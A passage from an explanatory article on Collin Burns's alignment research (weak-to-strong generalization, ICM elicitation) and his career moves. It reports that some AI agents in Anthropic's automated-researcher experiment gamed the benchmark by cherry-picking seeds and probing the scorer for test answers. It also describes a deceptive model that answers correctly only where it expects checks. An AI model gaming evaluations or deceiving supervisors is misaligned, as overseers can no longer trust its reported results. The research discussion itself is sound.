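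Burns and colleagues checked this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The weak supervisor, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, scored 56.6%. A student made by training a probe on one of the newer models with AlexNet's labels scored 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%. A student built on a stronger model scored 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Both students beat AlexNet, so the effect doesn't require a model to have seen human answers in pretraining. But recognizing everyday objects is far from superhuman work. The second student was more accurate than the first but had a lower PGR (42% versus 58%) because its ceiling was so much higher, which is a limitation of PGR.

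### Objections and replies

When Burns presented the work in December 2023, in a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an audience member asked whether the strong model would do better if researchers ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that asking the model directly was competitive for the very largest models but much worse for smaller ones, and that there were strong reasons to expect it to stop working in the future. The paper explains that prompting encourages a model to continue text as a person might, which is little use if no person would give the right answer.

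Some results still support the objection. In chess, students trained by very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. On seven language tasks, showing the largest models five weakly labeled examples in a prompt worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, although the confidence loss generally beat both.

Another listener asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as intended when there were no correct answers to test it against. Burns suggested checking whether the training data allows several different generalizations. If models that fit the data equally well give different answers to new questions, researchers should not trust any of them. This check would detect some failures, but it could miss one if the models agreed because they had all learned to imitate people. Burns said the problem was important and mostly a matter for future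 work.

Burns and colleagues raised two more problems. They measured how accurately reward models predict preferences, but did not train a chatbot to maximize the reward models' scores. Such a chatbot could exploit errors that an accuracy test misses. They left this for later experiments. They also assumed that the pretrained model has no long-term goals and is not already trying to deceive anyone. A model trying to mislead its supervisor could answer correctly wherever it expected a check and falsely elsewhere, and still have a high PGR. They did not argue that this assumption was likely to be true, and said that researchers needed to test it. OpenAI also planned for the team to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's techniques would detect them.

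### Theory and later experiments

To encourage other researchers, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced open-source code and a $10 million grants program. Researchers have since tried to explain in theory when a student can beat its teacher. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the student's improvement to correcting some of the wrong labels and generalizing to kinds of examples that the labels cover poorly.

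*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more precise result. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. The reason is easiest to see with squared errors. Imagine everything the student can represent as a flat plane that contains the truth, with the weak labels at a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the plane directly below the labels. By Pythagoras's theorem,

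teacher's squared error = squared disagreement + student's squared error

If the teacher's squared error is 0.25 and the squared disagreement is 0.09, the student's squared error is 0.16. If the student can represent the teacher's mistakes exactly, the weak labels are already on the plane, so the disagreement is zero and the student gains nothing. This matches the result when Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the question. In the same 2025 paper, results for classification depend on a reasonably accurate and well-calibrated teacher, and on stopping before the student fits the weak labels too closely.

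In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used small, publicly available Qwen models, with about 0.5 billion parameters for the supervisor and 4 billion for the student. The main task was again to predict which chat response people preferred. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. This is close to OpenAI's disappointing results on reward modeling, which used different models and data.

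Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined both lines of Burns's research. It trained a CCS probe on the student's activations, used the weak labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true", and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the weak label agreed. It then adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed consistent when the two responses were swapped.

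The 0.97 is probably too high. Agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some cheated, for example by keeping whichever random seeds scored best, or by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out individual test answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified hacks, but repeated scoring on the same test can inflate results even without cheating.

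Tests on new tasks are a better guide. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the improvement of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78. The method used the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak labels, and on the production data those preferences were too slight to help much. The researchers suspected that they had not elicited the model's knowledge well enough, and they had tried only a very simple way of asking for it.

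A few months later, Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and evaluated the results with measures other than PGR. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. For weak-to-strong training itself, the production trial still shows that a method can nearly close the gap between two small models but barely help a large one.

### The end of the Superalignment team

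Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote both the OpenAI paper and Anthropic's agent study. Their team at OpenAI lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, as Lazzaro (2024) recounts in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*.

Leike said publicly that he resigned because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). He thought safety had lost out to "shiny products". In his resignation thread, which *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes at length, he added that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Lazzaro cites earlier reporting by Fortune that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised.

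Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue working on weak-to-strong generalization, along with scalable oversight and automated alignment research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named Burns among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI. He also went to Anthropic.

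## Burns after OpenAI, and the other 2021 fellows

Burns joined Anthropic in December 2024, at least three months after he left OpenAI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, got the date from his LinkedIn profile. The profile lists him as a member of technical staff, a general title for researchers and engineers. About a year later, Anthropic listed him as a possible mentor in a call for applications to its Fellows Program, which pays people to do four months of AI safety research. The list also included Leike; Ethan Perez, a 2020 Open Philanthropy fellow; and Fabien Roger, who wrote the 2023 critique of CCS.

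*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) returned to the label-free approach of CCS, and all four were among its fifteen authors. Burns is listed eleventh. Researchers in this field usually list the people who did most of the work first, so he probably had a smaller part in this paper than in the CCS and weak-to-strong papers.

### A search for labels that fit together

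The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model and a few thousand unlabeled claims, such as "Los Angeles gets less rain than Boston". It labels each claim true or false and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. ICM uses only the probabilities the model assigns to the words "True" and "False", whereas CCS uses the model's activations.

To score a set of labels, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other labeled claims, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. They do this for every claim. If the labels follow an idea the model already has, such as truth, each one is easy to predict from the rest. If they follow no pattern, the model can do little better than guess. The score is

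U = α · P − I

where P, the "mutual predictability", is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, I counts the contradictions between labels, and α is a weight that starts at 50. Suppose there are four claims. If the model gives every hidden label a probability of 0.9, P is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42, which contributes −21 to the score. If it gives each one 0.5, P is −2.77 and contributes −139.

If labels only had to be predictable, labeling everything true would work. The researchers prevent this with simple rules that require no knowledge of the correct answers. Two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct, for example, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A.

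Two thousand claims have 2^2000 possible sets of labels, so ICM builds up one set gradually. It gives random labels to about eight claims and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, preferably an unlabeled one with a logical connection to claims that already have labels.
2. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims involved and choose the one with the highest score.
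4. Keep the new set if its score is higher than before. If the score has fallen by d, keep the new set anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. ICM has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 when T is 10, but only a 0.7% chance when T is 1. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search get away from a bad start. ICM can also relabel earlier claims. When the researchers deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

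Like CCS, the method uses logical consistency in place of labels. It largely avoids CCS's problem of telling which side means "true", because the model has already learned the meanings of the words "True" and "False", so reversing every label should normally lower the score. Wen and colleagues added mutual predictability because Farquhar and colleagues had shown that many features besides truth are logically consistent. Most of the method's performance came from predictability. Without the consistency rules, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately, although on another the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label.

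Wen and colleagues' approach borrows fine-tuning on imperfect labels from weak-to-strong generalization. They describe it as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the researchers ignore the weak human supervisor altogether.

### Results against human labels

Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The tasks were to check solutions to grade-school math problems, recognize true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, choose the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses, and guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table compares fine-tuning on ICM's labels with fine-tuning on labels from other sources. The datasets' own labels are ground truth except for chat responses, where each label comes from a single crowdworker. The CCS figures are for the best probe from any layer.

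| Task | ICM | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Chat responses | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog authors | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | – |

ICM came within about one percentage point of ground-truth labels where they existed. The researchers were suspicious of results this good, so they reran the method on a file with the labels removed. One of them also used separately written code to reproduce the findings on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

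Another possible explanation is that Llama had seen the answers in pretraining, which outsiders can't check. Wen and colleagues point out that the models scored only 48% on math, 50% on chat responses and 60% on misconceptions when asked directly. This is only partly reassuring, since ICM is meant to bring out what direct questions don't.

The blog task comes closest to the problem of supervising a system that is better than its supervisors. Five paid annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right, and the model reached 80% without their help. But the annotators were not experts at this task, and the researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. The result doesn't show that the method would work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

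In the most ambitious experiment, the researchers trained a chat assistant using labels from ICM. They ran ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant on the reward model's scores. They trained a second assistant the same way, using Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM version was better at chat and safety and worse at math and coding. The scores came from the reward model Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how well each assistant met Anthropic's existing standard, not how people would rate it.

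Tests of the reward models were less favorable. With 5,000 examples each, ICM did slightly better than human labels on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two especially hard sets of questions, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The opposite trend would be more encouraging if unsupervised methods are meant for models that surpass their supervisors. Wen and colleagues still expect the trend to reverse once models are broadly better than people at these tasks. ICM had a clear advantage when human labels were scarce, with 5,000 of its labels beating 512 human ones on both models.

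### What the method cannot find

ICM can only elicit concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, the researchers imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, then asked the model to pick the better poem from pairs in which only one contained the word. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. People would therefore still have to tell a model which principles to follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

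*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that covers ICM, debate between models, and related methods. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its own answers. More probable sets of answers have shorter descriptions. For instance, a set with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to specify, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Choosing the most coherent answers therefore means choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by the pretrained model's probabilities. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available standard of simplicity because it has learned from the largest available sample of data. The rule about the sun is complicated by that standard, so the theory also fits the failure.

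ICM doesn't remove the older worry about a model that imitates people, since popular opinions also form a coherent pattern. The result on common misconceptions is encouraging, because ICM mostly found the true answers rather than the popular ones. But where everyone is wrong, the popular answer might be more predictable than the true one.

### Four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the US government, but he lost the job within days. The Biden administration had created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

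According to MeriTalk's summary of a *Washington Post* report, Burns had to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk.

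The conservative news site the Daily Signal gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

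These accounts may describe the same events. Someone four days into a government job is probably still being onboarded, and Mitchell's article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, according to a note beneath it. The important difference is that the Commerce Department gave no reason, so its statement neither confirms nor contradicts the one in the *Post*.

Later reports add little independent evidence. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* blames Burns's ties to Anthropic without naming a source. Khanna (2026), a letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary, attributes a similar view to "many" people and cites the *Post*. The explanation is plausible given the dispute with Anthropic. But Burns's employer was no secret, so if the explanation is right, whoever approved the appointment either did not consult the White House or did not expect it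 to object. None of these accounts mentions Open Philanthropy.

Fall resigned in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, became acting director, and the center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The other fellows and the question of company jobs

Burns and Jesse Mu, another 2021 fellow, both joined Anthropic. Mu was there by January 2024, when the company published *Sleeper Agents*, a paper he co-wrote about hidden harmful behavior that survives safety training. Jared Quincy Davis founded Foundry, a company that sells computing power for AI. Meena Jagadeesan stayed in academic research after her doctorate, and Tan Zhi-Xuan joined the faculty of the National University of Singapore.

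Two of the five therefore went to a company that builds the most advanced models. The objection to philanthropic funding with this result is that donors subsidize a wealthy company's recruitment by paying to train its future employees. The usual defense is that safety researchers need to work where the models are built.

Training programs are an important source of staff. MATS, a ten-week program that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, advertises that its alumni have gone on to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic says that over 40% of the people in earlier rounds of its own Fellows Program received full-time offers. It also says in a job advertisement that most recent hires to its Alignment Science team came through that program and similar ones.

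Anthropic also pays its fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, or more than $60,000 over four months, and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Open Philanthropy's fellows received a stipend of $40,000 a year. A company that spends this much on trainees does not need a charity to find them, so the objection is fairly strong for short programs that lead straight to a company job, but weaker for a doctoral fellowship. Anthropic's program offers four months on a project that fits the company's research priorities, whereas Open Philanthropy offered up to five years on any topic in AI, and two of its five fellows remained in academia.

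The ICM paper gives some support to the argument about access. Anyone with enough computing power could have run the Llama experiments, which, like the CCS experiments, needed only publicly available models. But training the Claude assistant required an unreleased pretrained model, Anthropic's human labels and its reward model. Outsiders could not have found out that good human labels still beat ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet.

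Wen and colleagues present ICM as a practical way to turn the most advanced pretrained models into general assistants, which Anthropic sells. A method that needs fewer human labels could make these products cheaper as well as help people supervise systems they can't evaluate. The researchers published it, so other companies and academics can use it too, but a donor could not easily support this kind of safety work without also speeding up commercial AI.

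Researchers' work inside a company also depends on the company's priorities, as the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. If the *Post* is right, a job at an AI company can also count against someone in government. CAISI needs people who understand how advanced models work, and many of those people have worked for the companies whose models it tests.
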